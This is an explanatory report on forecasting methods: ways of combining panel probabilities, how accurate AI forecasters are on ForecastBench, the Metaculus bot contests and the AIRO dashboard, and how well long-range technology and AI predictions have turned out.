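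Karger and colleagues accept that reciprocal scores are imperfect proxies for accuracy. They suggest pairing each reciprocal question with a forecast of the real outcome and trusting the scores only where they reduce noise or bias, or predict what happens. They also hope to use the scores for judgments that never get an objective answer, such as which explanation is most insightful. Their stronger argument is that the realistic alternative is no reward, and the lottery group did worse. This argument justifies using reciprocal scoring to motivate people, but it doesn't justify treating agreement between two teams as evidence that they are right.

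The XPT used a cautious version of this method. For long-range questions, participants gave their own beliefs without a reward, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, with a reward for each prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were better at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This could mean that good judges are less worried, or that people who know what a group thinks tend to think like its typical member.

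Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, in which people's pay depends on what others say. LEAP's question about its panelists' future votes on AI scenarios is similar. The simplest form of peer prediction pays two people for giving matching answers, but this draws out only what both already know and gives nobody a reason to reveal an unusual insight. In Bayesian truth serum, people answer a question and also predict what share of others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of a panel expects a treaty and the average prediction was 20%, those who expect one earn a bonus even though they are a minority, and they earn it whether or not there is ever a treaty.

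### Four ways to combine a panel

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. In the table, p stands for a forecaster's probability and o for the matching odds.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 7.3% |
| Median | the middle answer | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then O/(1 + O) | 1.6% |
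| The same, extremised | Oᵃ/(1 + Oᵃ), here with a = 1.5 | 0.2% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answer. The 30% answer contributes 6 of the mean's 7.3 percentage points, and if it had been 60%, the mean would be 13.3%. If the lowest answer had been one in a million instead of 0.1%, the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.6% to 0.4%. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero. Panels that answer in "1 in X" form are more likely to give such tiny numbers, so combining their answers with the geometric mean can lower the result further.

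The mean is the natural choice for someone who thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which. It also keeps a set of probabilities coherent. Suppose three people judge which of three companies will be first, and each gives a different company 80% and the other two 10% each. The means add up to 100%. The medians, all 10%, add up to 30%, and the geometric means of odds, converted back to probabilities, add up to about 80%. The mean's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the members' scores.

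The geometric mean of odds suits people who share a general approach but have noisy judgment, because it treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate of a small risk as about equally serious. It also gives the same result whether each person updates on new information before the answers are combined or the organiser updates the combined figure afterwards. If a discovery triples everyone's odds of a catastrophe, the geometric mean rises to 4.7% either way. The arithmetic mean rises to 14.9% if each person updates first, and to 19.2% if the organiser updates the combined figure.

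The median filters out typing errors and deliberate exaggeration. In the XPT, it was much more accurate than the typical participant on short-range questions, though no more accurate than extrapolating a simple trend. But it doesn't show how alarmed the most worried people are, which a planner may need to know.

Forecasters hedge because each holds only part of the evidence. Extremising corrects for this by moving the combined probability away from 50%. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Someone who knew all five pieces should estimate 98.6%. If all five people had found the same piece, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. The right amount of extremising lies between these two cases and depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

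There is good evidence that making forecasts more extreme helps on short-range questions. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) describes an earlier study in which analysts' forecasts were underconfident, and making them more extreme removed much of the bias. But the same adjustment will make a group overconfident if it is already confident enough.

For rare events, extremising can push a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose five people start from a base rate of 1%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 3%. Together their evidence would justify about 73%, but the usual formula with a = 1.5 cuts the 3% to about 0.5%. This happens because the formula moves estimates away from 50%, when it should move them away from the 1% base rate. Extremising a panel's forecast of catastrophe therefore requires knowing what probabilities its members started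 from.

Any of these rules can also give some people more weight than others. Organisers of long-range panels can't weight people by their accuracy on the question itself, but they can check whether each person's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they fit together. Collins, Mandel and colleagues report in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that giving more weight to coherent forecasters can improve the group's accuracy. Checking coherence requires extra questions, such as asking for the probability of an event and, elsewhere in the survey, the probability of its opposite.

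### Panels split into camps

The choice of rule matters most when a panel contains two camps. In the institute's debate on AI risk, 11 worried people started with a median of 25% and 11 sceptics with a median of 0.1%. The table shows the results if every member gave exactly their camp's median, and then if one person joined either side.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
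| 11 worried, 11 sceptical | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 11 worried, 12 sceptical | 12.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 12 worried, 11 sceptical | 13.1% | 25% | 2.0% |

The median is 250 times higher if the extra person is worried than if they are a sceptic. The other two rules are steadier, but they differ by a factor of about seven, and each gives a number that nobody on the panel believes. Both also depend on the organiser's decision to invite roughly equal numbers from each camp.

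In such cases the disagreement is the main finding. A planner who thinks either camp could be right should calculate expected losses using the mean of the two estimates, weighted by how much she trusts each camp. If she gives the worried camp only a 10% chance of being right, her estimate is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 2.6%. Most of that comes from the worried camp's estimate, even though she thinks that camp is probably wrong.

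### What to publish

Organisers often publish a median with a confidence interval, which readers can mistake for the range of opinion. In the XPT, the upper end of the 95% interval for extinction risk was only about twice the lower end for superforecasters, and five times for specialists in extinction risk. Like the Delphi panel's interval, these intervals show only how precisely the group's median was estimated.

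Organisers should publish every individual answer or, with a large panel, the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles, with separate results for any camps. They should also name the combining rule, chosen before seeing the answers, and give the result under a second rule that treats high answers differently. If a government would pay for a precaution against any risk above 2%, the mean of the five-person panel says to buy it and the median says not to. A report on that panel could say:

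> We asked for percentages and showed no comparison events. The five answers were 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. We chose in advance to use the median, which is 1%. The mean is 7.3%, mostly because of the forecaster who answered 30%, whose reasons we print in full.

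## Using AI models as forecasters

Recruiting a human panel takes weeks, and its members tire after a few dozen questions. AI models can answer thousands, and by the summer of 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as very good human ones on questions that close within months. But scenario work mostly needs probabilities for rarer and more distant events, for which neither people nor AI models have a track record.

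### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program known as a scaffold, which Alexander (2026) describes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The scaffold leads the model through the research. A typical one works like this:

1. The program breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It collects recent articles and data, and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
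3. The model reasons about the evidence and gives a probability.
4. The program repeats this with other models, or several times with the same one, and combines the answers, often by taking the median.

Metaculus publishes the instructions it gives its own bots. Before answering, the bots must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and a short scenario for each answer. Metaculus also tells them to lean towards the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions, but the same habit led superforecasters to underestimate AI.

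Averaging a model's answers to a repeated question reduces random variation. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the same question five times each. Nearly half of the variation in single answers came from models answering differently from one run to the next, and averaging five runs cut that share to 15%. Averaging can't remove an error that a model makes every time.

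Many AI forecasters gather evidence, discuss it in prose and then pick a number without showing how they got it. The agent in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the steps explicit. It calculates a starting probability from a numerical model, such as one of share prices, and gives each piece of outside news an odds multiplier. For example, a starting probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Two pieces of news with multipliers of 2 and 0.8 change the odds to 0.4, which gives a forecast of 29%. The agent also has to merge news items that share a cause, to avoid the double counting that was a problem in cross-impact programs.

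On Polymarket questions that closed in April and May 2026, the agent using GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.134 for an ordinary search agent using the same model and 0.149 for the market's prices. Many of the questions were about shares, cryptocurrencies and sport, which suit numerical models, whereas a forecast of a treaty on AI training would have to start from someone's judgment.

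### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Each round has 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and 250 market questions from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The superforecasters' scores come from July 2024, when 39 of them answered one round. AI systems answer new rounds, so the institute adjusts every score for question difficulty.

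In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, the top one from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for any AI system. The institute warned that the uncertainty ranges overlap a lot, and that its adjustment becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age.

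For market questions, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the market price. Forecasters see a price from ten days before the deadline, so they can do fairly well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reanalysed the results and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after he corrected for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it significantly. The superforecasters' Brier score on 57 market questions was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market.

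Dominus also compared the institute's own baseline models with and without the market price. On an index where answering 50% every time scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These were plain models without the leading systems' tools, so their scores understate what AI can do without a price. But questions about 2050 rarely have a useful market price, so scores earned with one are a poor guide to how well a model will forecast them.

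Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to how people report these results. Its *Not So Fast* says that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, although discussion and updating are central to their method. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment's head, Warren Hatch, writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters and the newer models have not answered any of the same questions.

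Other complaints are about omissions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) criticises people who cited the preliminary leaderboard as evidence of parity, because that leaderboard covers only dataset questions, where AI has the largest advantage. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes how a summary of a LEAP survey called superforecasters the "most bullish" group, since their median date for AI beating the benchmark was 2028, but omitted the doubts they expressed in the full report. One superforecaster wrote that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance.

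These objections are good reasons not to claim that AI has overtaken superforecasters, but they don't show that superforecasters are still ahead. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for the autumn of 2026. Until its results arrive, contests in which people and AI models answer the same questions are better evidence.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs contests between bots and its professional forecasters, known as Pros. The bots answer several hundred questions, and ten Pros answer some of the same ones. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. It then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it.

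| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the Pros had given the actual outcome a probability of 80%, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 would mean that they gave it 79%.

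Metaculus published the spring result in September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the bots' and the Pros' scores ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, so the bots may have been slightly better or clearly worse. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros' lead in the summer was again too small to be significant. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the spring, compared with four in the summer.

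Good Judgment's July article had pointed out that Metaculus's Pros won every contest "by a large margin". By September that was out of date.

In the summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, better than the −12.08 that all 274 scored together. A median can filter out a few bad forecasts, but it doesn't solve the problem when most of the forecasts are weak.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says the models are now close. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. He adds that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

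### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The models forecast weekly, and the headline figure is the median of their four forecasts.

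The table compares the first forecasts, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), with LEAP experts' answers to similar questions a few months earlier. A catastrophe again means the death of at least 10% of the world's people.

| Catastrophe by | Caused by AI: models | Caused by AI: LEAP experts | Any cause: models | Any cause: LEAP experts |
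|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' median estimate for 2050 is three times the experts'. Individual models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four estimates is the average of the middle two, and neither of those can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three models were therefore well above the experts and one was slightly below. The four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

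The institute also asked how the risk depends on AI progress. The models' median forecast for the top score on the capabilities index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose. The combined increase was a factor of 1.42, which would raise a probability of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

The main argument for trusting these figures is that models do well on ForecastBench. But ForecastBench scores come from questions that have already closed, most within months, while AIRO's questions run as far as 2100. The institute calls automated forecasting a supplement to asking people. It says the forecasts in its white paper on how policies would change the risk are preliminary.

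Other forecasts on the dashboard are easy to misquote. AIRO tracks harm from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI in bands of severity, and an event can reach a band through deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so a forecast for that band also covers events that kill fewer than 100,000 people.

The forecast can also move because the panel has changed. When a stronger model replaces one of the four, a jump in the median may reflect how the new model tends to forecast, not new information about the world. Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates of existential risk. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would separate the effect of the replacement from the effect of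 news.

### Why 241 models agree

Kauk's question, taken from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date specified. The models came from 33 developers, but their answers were very close together.

| | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 241 AI models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |

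The agreement in the first row may not be strong evidence for a risk of about 10%. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments and thinks they probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys of experts. The short explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of the answers. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their ranges towards higher risks.

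Answers varied less among newer models than among older ones. This may be because newer models assess their own abilities more accurately, or because they share more training data. Kauk suggests investigating this by withholding the published estimates from a model's training and seeing whether its answer changes.

Agreement between models that learned from the same text adds little, and there is a formula for how little. If each forecast has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of n forecasts is

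σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With an invented correlation of 0.6, four models are worth 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand models are worth fewer than 1.7.

### Conditional questions and AI progress

Scenario work depends on conditional forecasts, and AI models have been weak at them. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models didn't seem to fully understand the concept. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement, think models still trail top superforecasters, and are working on a benchmark to measure the gap. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts. AIRO's factor of 1.42 is also a conditional forecast, so it deserves less trust than the headline figures.

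Causal questions are even harder to check, so the institute has turned to saved games from the strategy game Freeciv. As an invented example, suppose researchers want to know whether an alliance helps a country win. They play on from the same save 1,000 times, and the country forms an alliance in 100 of those games and wins 60 of those 100. The correct probability of a win given an alliance is therefore 60%.

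The researchers then return to the saved game, give the country an alliance and play it out another 1,000 times. The country wins 400 of these games, so the right answer to the causal question is 40%. The conditional answer is higher because strong countries attract allies and would often have won anyway. An AI forecaster that answers 60% to both questions has confused them, and the researchers can measure the size of its error. Success would show that a model can tell the two questions apart, but because a game has fixed rules, it would not show that the model knows how governments would react to a licensing law.

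AI models also tend to underestimate AI, as humans do. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, according to Alexander. OpenAI's mathematicians announced the Navier–Stokes result in September.

This matters for AIRO because its models first forecast how capable AI will become. If they underestimate progress, their own conditional answers imply that their estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too low. Other factors, such as too many alarming essays in the training data, could make the estimates too high, and the two errors may not cancel.

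### Panels made of models

Organisers can run a Delphi panel with models in place of people. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus contest to groups of three models. Each model answered alone, read all three answers and their reasoning, and answered again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others were three copies of one model. The table shows the log score of each group's median forecast as a penalty, so lower is better.

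| Group | Information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | The same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | The same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Discussion improved forecasts by about 4% among different models but not among copies of one model. Only the first row's change was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would miss the usual stricter threshold of 0.0125 for four tests. Schneider and Schramm had expected models to gain by pooling facts, but the extra facts they supplied did not improve accuracy even before the discussion. The gain, if it is real, probably came from models seeing a different line of reasoning.

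That result is a reason for caution about simulated experts, such as those in SaferAI's study of cyberattacks. An organiser can have one copy of a model answer as a bank's security chief and another as a police investigator, and run as many rounds as they like. The answers will differ, but they all draw on the same training. Agreement among the copies therefore mainly shows one model's estimate, and the spread of their answers may have little to do with how much real experts disagree.

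Cooke's method weights experts by their answers to seed questions. A model's training data may already include the answers, such as last year's cybercrime losses, so answering well would reflect recall rather than judgment. The organiser has to use questions whose answers became public after the model's training ended, and block searches that would reveal the answers.

Models are better suited to coherence checks, which people find tedious. A program can ask a model for the probability of an event by 2030, 2040 and 2050, of the event and its opposite, and of the whole and its parts. It can ask each question in a fresh conversation so that the model can't match its earlier answers. AIRO's published medians pass two such checks. The probabilities rise with the date, and the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI is never higher than that of a catastrophe from any cause.

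AIRO's conditional questions allow another check. A model should give the capabilities index equal chances of ending up above or below the model's own median forecast, so its overall risk estimate must be the average of its two conditional estimates. If it gives 0.47% overall and 0.6% for the upper half, it has to give 0.34% for the lower half, and repeating 0.47% would be inconsistent.

### Hundreds of branches

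Models could fill in far larger conditional trees than the 16-future tree that people completed. A tree with ten signs has 1,024 futures, and each needs a probability and a risk, which makes 2,048 answers. Four models that each answered everything five times would produce 40,960. Alexander thinks this might add only modestly to the cost of using the models. Models would also let an organiser rate all 75 questions from the conditional tree interviews in full, or ask every question both as a percentage and as "1 in X".

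Those 1,024 futures have an average probability of about 0.1%, a range in which the format of a question greatly changed people's answers. It is therefore safer to have the model estimate the probability of each sign given the earlier ones, as in a tree, and have a program multiply the results.

More branches don't correct an error at the top of the tree. In the earlier example of slow, moderate and fast progress, a forecaster gave fast progress 20% and put the total risk of disaster at 4.8%. Suppose every model also gives fast progress 20%, but the right figure is 50%, with slow progress at 20% and moderate at 30%. The total risk should then be 8.6%. Dividing fast progress into 500 branches would still leave their combined probability at 20% and the total risk at 4.8%, however well the models estimated the risk in each branch.

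An organiser can therefore estimate the first split separately, asking both people and models and comparing their answers with an extrapolation of recent trends. She can then use the models to estimate the branches below it. Because those estimates stay the same, she can recalculate the total with fast progress at 20%, 35% and 50% without new forecasts.

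## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

An organiser who estimates the chance of fast progress from people, AI models and a trend line needs to know how far to trust each over ten years or more. Researchers have graded well over a thousand old predictions about technology, some made more than thirty years ahead, but the results depend heavily on the grader. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions came true. A critic checked a list that a supporter had cited as evidence for that figure and judged that 7% of the predictions on it had come true.

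### Grading an old forecast

A grader gathers old documents, picks out the statements about the future, decides which came true and reports the share that did. Each step can raise or lower that share.

The easiest forecasts to find are the famous ones, and some are famous because they came true. In 2014, newspapers praised Isaac Asimov for having described that year accurately in 1964. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, point out that the praise was anecdotal. People grading old forecasts can avoid this bias by choosing their documents before checking any predictions.

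Many old forecasts are also too vague to grade, as Muehlhauser (2019) found when he reviewed them for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet met that description depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. RAND's forecast of general immunisation, listed earlier as a miss, is arguably a success if it meant only that many people would be vaccinated against several common diseases. Graders usually drop the vaguest statements, so their results describe unusually careful forecasts.

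Few old forecasts come with probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. If half of someone's forecasts come true, she was well calibrated if she gave them a 50% chance, but not if she gave them 90%. Verbal estimates are easy to misread. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy seems to have taken it as much more encouraging.

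The share of correct forecasts also depends on how easy they were. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, about 3% above the true figure of about 370. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overestimated the rise by almost a quarter. Muehlhauser found that graders can rarely compare old forecasts with the predictions of a simple rule or the guesses of ordinary educated people at the time.

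Finally, graders differ in strictness. The software engineer Dan Luu graded nine predictions that another engineer, Steve Yegge, made in 2004. Luu gave them 4.5 out of nine when judged as written, but seven or eight if being roughly right was enough. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had a language model grade some of Asimov's predictions on the scale that human graders had used. The model and the human graders agreed on seven of the ten predictions both had graded.

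### Inventions and weapons

The largest collection of technology forecasts comes from a project for the US Defense Department. Its analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon affected accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

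Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1980 for the year 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1994 and 2006. Kott and Perconti report that, by this rule, about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more, even though the rule gives distant forecasts a wider window. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers.

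Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, studied longer horizons. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior army scientists graded most of them as right or wrong, but could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, more than five times the 14% from the larger project.

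The gap comes largely from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if no army used it. Suppose a 1996 report forecast a new weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. The forecast is correct under their rule but wrong under the 30% rule, because the weapon arrived 15 years early and the window allows only seven. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". They warn that they did not count technologies the forecasters missed, which could matter more to an army than a few false alarms.

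The result of an older study falls between these. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely.

To get a clearer answer, Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up to Fye and colleagues' study, covering at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead. But Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it, because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a forecaster predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. The graders marked this wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985, outside the 30% window. They also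 included forecasts that something would not happen, such as that fusion power would not become a major energy source by 2000, which have no arrival date to grade.

### Science fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and he describes the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories, not for the accuracy of their predictions. In eight weeks, Arb's researchers searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and graded hundreds of predictions from it. Most had no clear date, so the researchers usually assumed the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

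The table covers predictions at least thirty years ahead. The last column comes from subtracting the purely technological predictions from the total.

| Writer | All predictions correct | About technology alone | About its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 32% of 37 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 40% of 110 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 19% of 26 |

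In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. The researchers dropped 69 predictions from the scoring as ambiguous or near misses. Counting those as wrong would lower the three writers' combined score from 44% to 37%, and counting them as right would raise it to 52%.

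*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb's own report, concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky adds that forecasters of advanced AI work much harder than the three writers did, so they should do at least as well. He argues that even a record like Asimov's would be good enough to take their forecasts seriously. This is a reasonable case for paying attention to them, but it doesn't mean that any particular forecast has a 44% chance of being right. The figure is an average over hundreds of predictions that varied widely in difficulty, and nobody knows how hard "human-level AI by 2040" is compared with them.

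Luu disagrees with Karnofsky and thinks futurists have a bad record. He graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and no one with enough clear predictions to score got more than 10% right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and Kurzweil got the 7% mentioned above. Other graders gave Kurzweil higher scores. They found that about half of his 1999 predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true, but that among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by nearly three to one.

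The futurists Luu evaluated promoted bold visions of the future, and he graded their predictions strictly, as written. He relied on memory to find people with better records, which he admits could bias the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, had won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. A forecaster can be right nearly every time this way without ever predicting a major change.

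The headline figures therefore answer different questions:

| Collection | Forecasts graded | Years ahead | What counts as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Part of a set of about 1,000 | 11 to 20 | The event happens close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 | A panel calls the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Karnofsky | 389 | 30 or more | A grader thinks it came true, leaving out unclear cases | 44% |
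| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 29 | A working system exists by the date, with partial credit in a few cases | 76% |

### Experts tested after 25 years

Philip Tetlock collected a rare set of long-range forecasts with probabilities attached. In 1988 and 1997, alongside the main research for *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to borders, including successful breakaways. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), after the last deadline passed in 2022.

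The study compared specialists with other well-educated forecasters and with two simple rules. One always predicted no change, and the other gave every country a probability of change equal to the actual frequency for that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
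| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Other forecasters' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both rules by wide margins over 10 and 25 years, and also beat the other forecasters. On borders, both groups beat the rule based on true frequencies, but the specialists did no better than the other forecasters. Errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons as the forecasts looked further ahead.

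Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the causes of nuclear proliferation are better understood than those of secession. Building a bomb depends on engineering that specialists know, and a few factors explain much of the rest, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and feels that its existence is threatened. Nobody has comparable knowledge of when a region will break away.

The evidence is thin. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. All five nuclear events came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the last two countries each count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. The significance tests treat every combination of country, year and period as a separate case, so Pakistan appears six times. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance.

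On average, the specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, and the other forecasters gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had.

Many forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for later dates. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave less for the later dates than this formula implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest. Constant risk is only an assumption, but anyone who gives 10% by 2031 and 15% by 2051 should be able to explain why the risk would fall.

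Tetlock's earlier finding that experts' accuracy declines towards chance after five years is easy to exaggerate. Muehlhauser looked up the original scores and found that, by Tetlock's measure, experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and those for mostly three to five years ahead captured about 13%.

### Predictions about AI

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions that Sarma and colleagues cite. They found that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If the forecasters had been tracking real progress, that gap should have shrunk over the decades.

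This is good evidence against trusting a bare opinion about when AI will arrive. It is weaker evidence against today's methods, because most of the 95 predictions were individual remarks, not projections of measured trends. The study also mainly checked whether the predictions were consistent with each other, since many had not yet come due.

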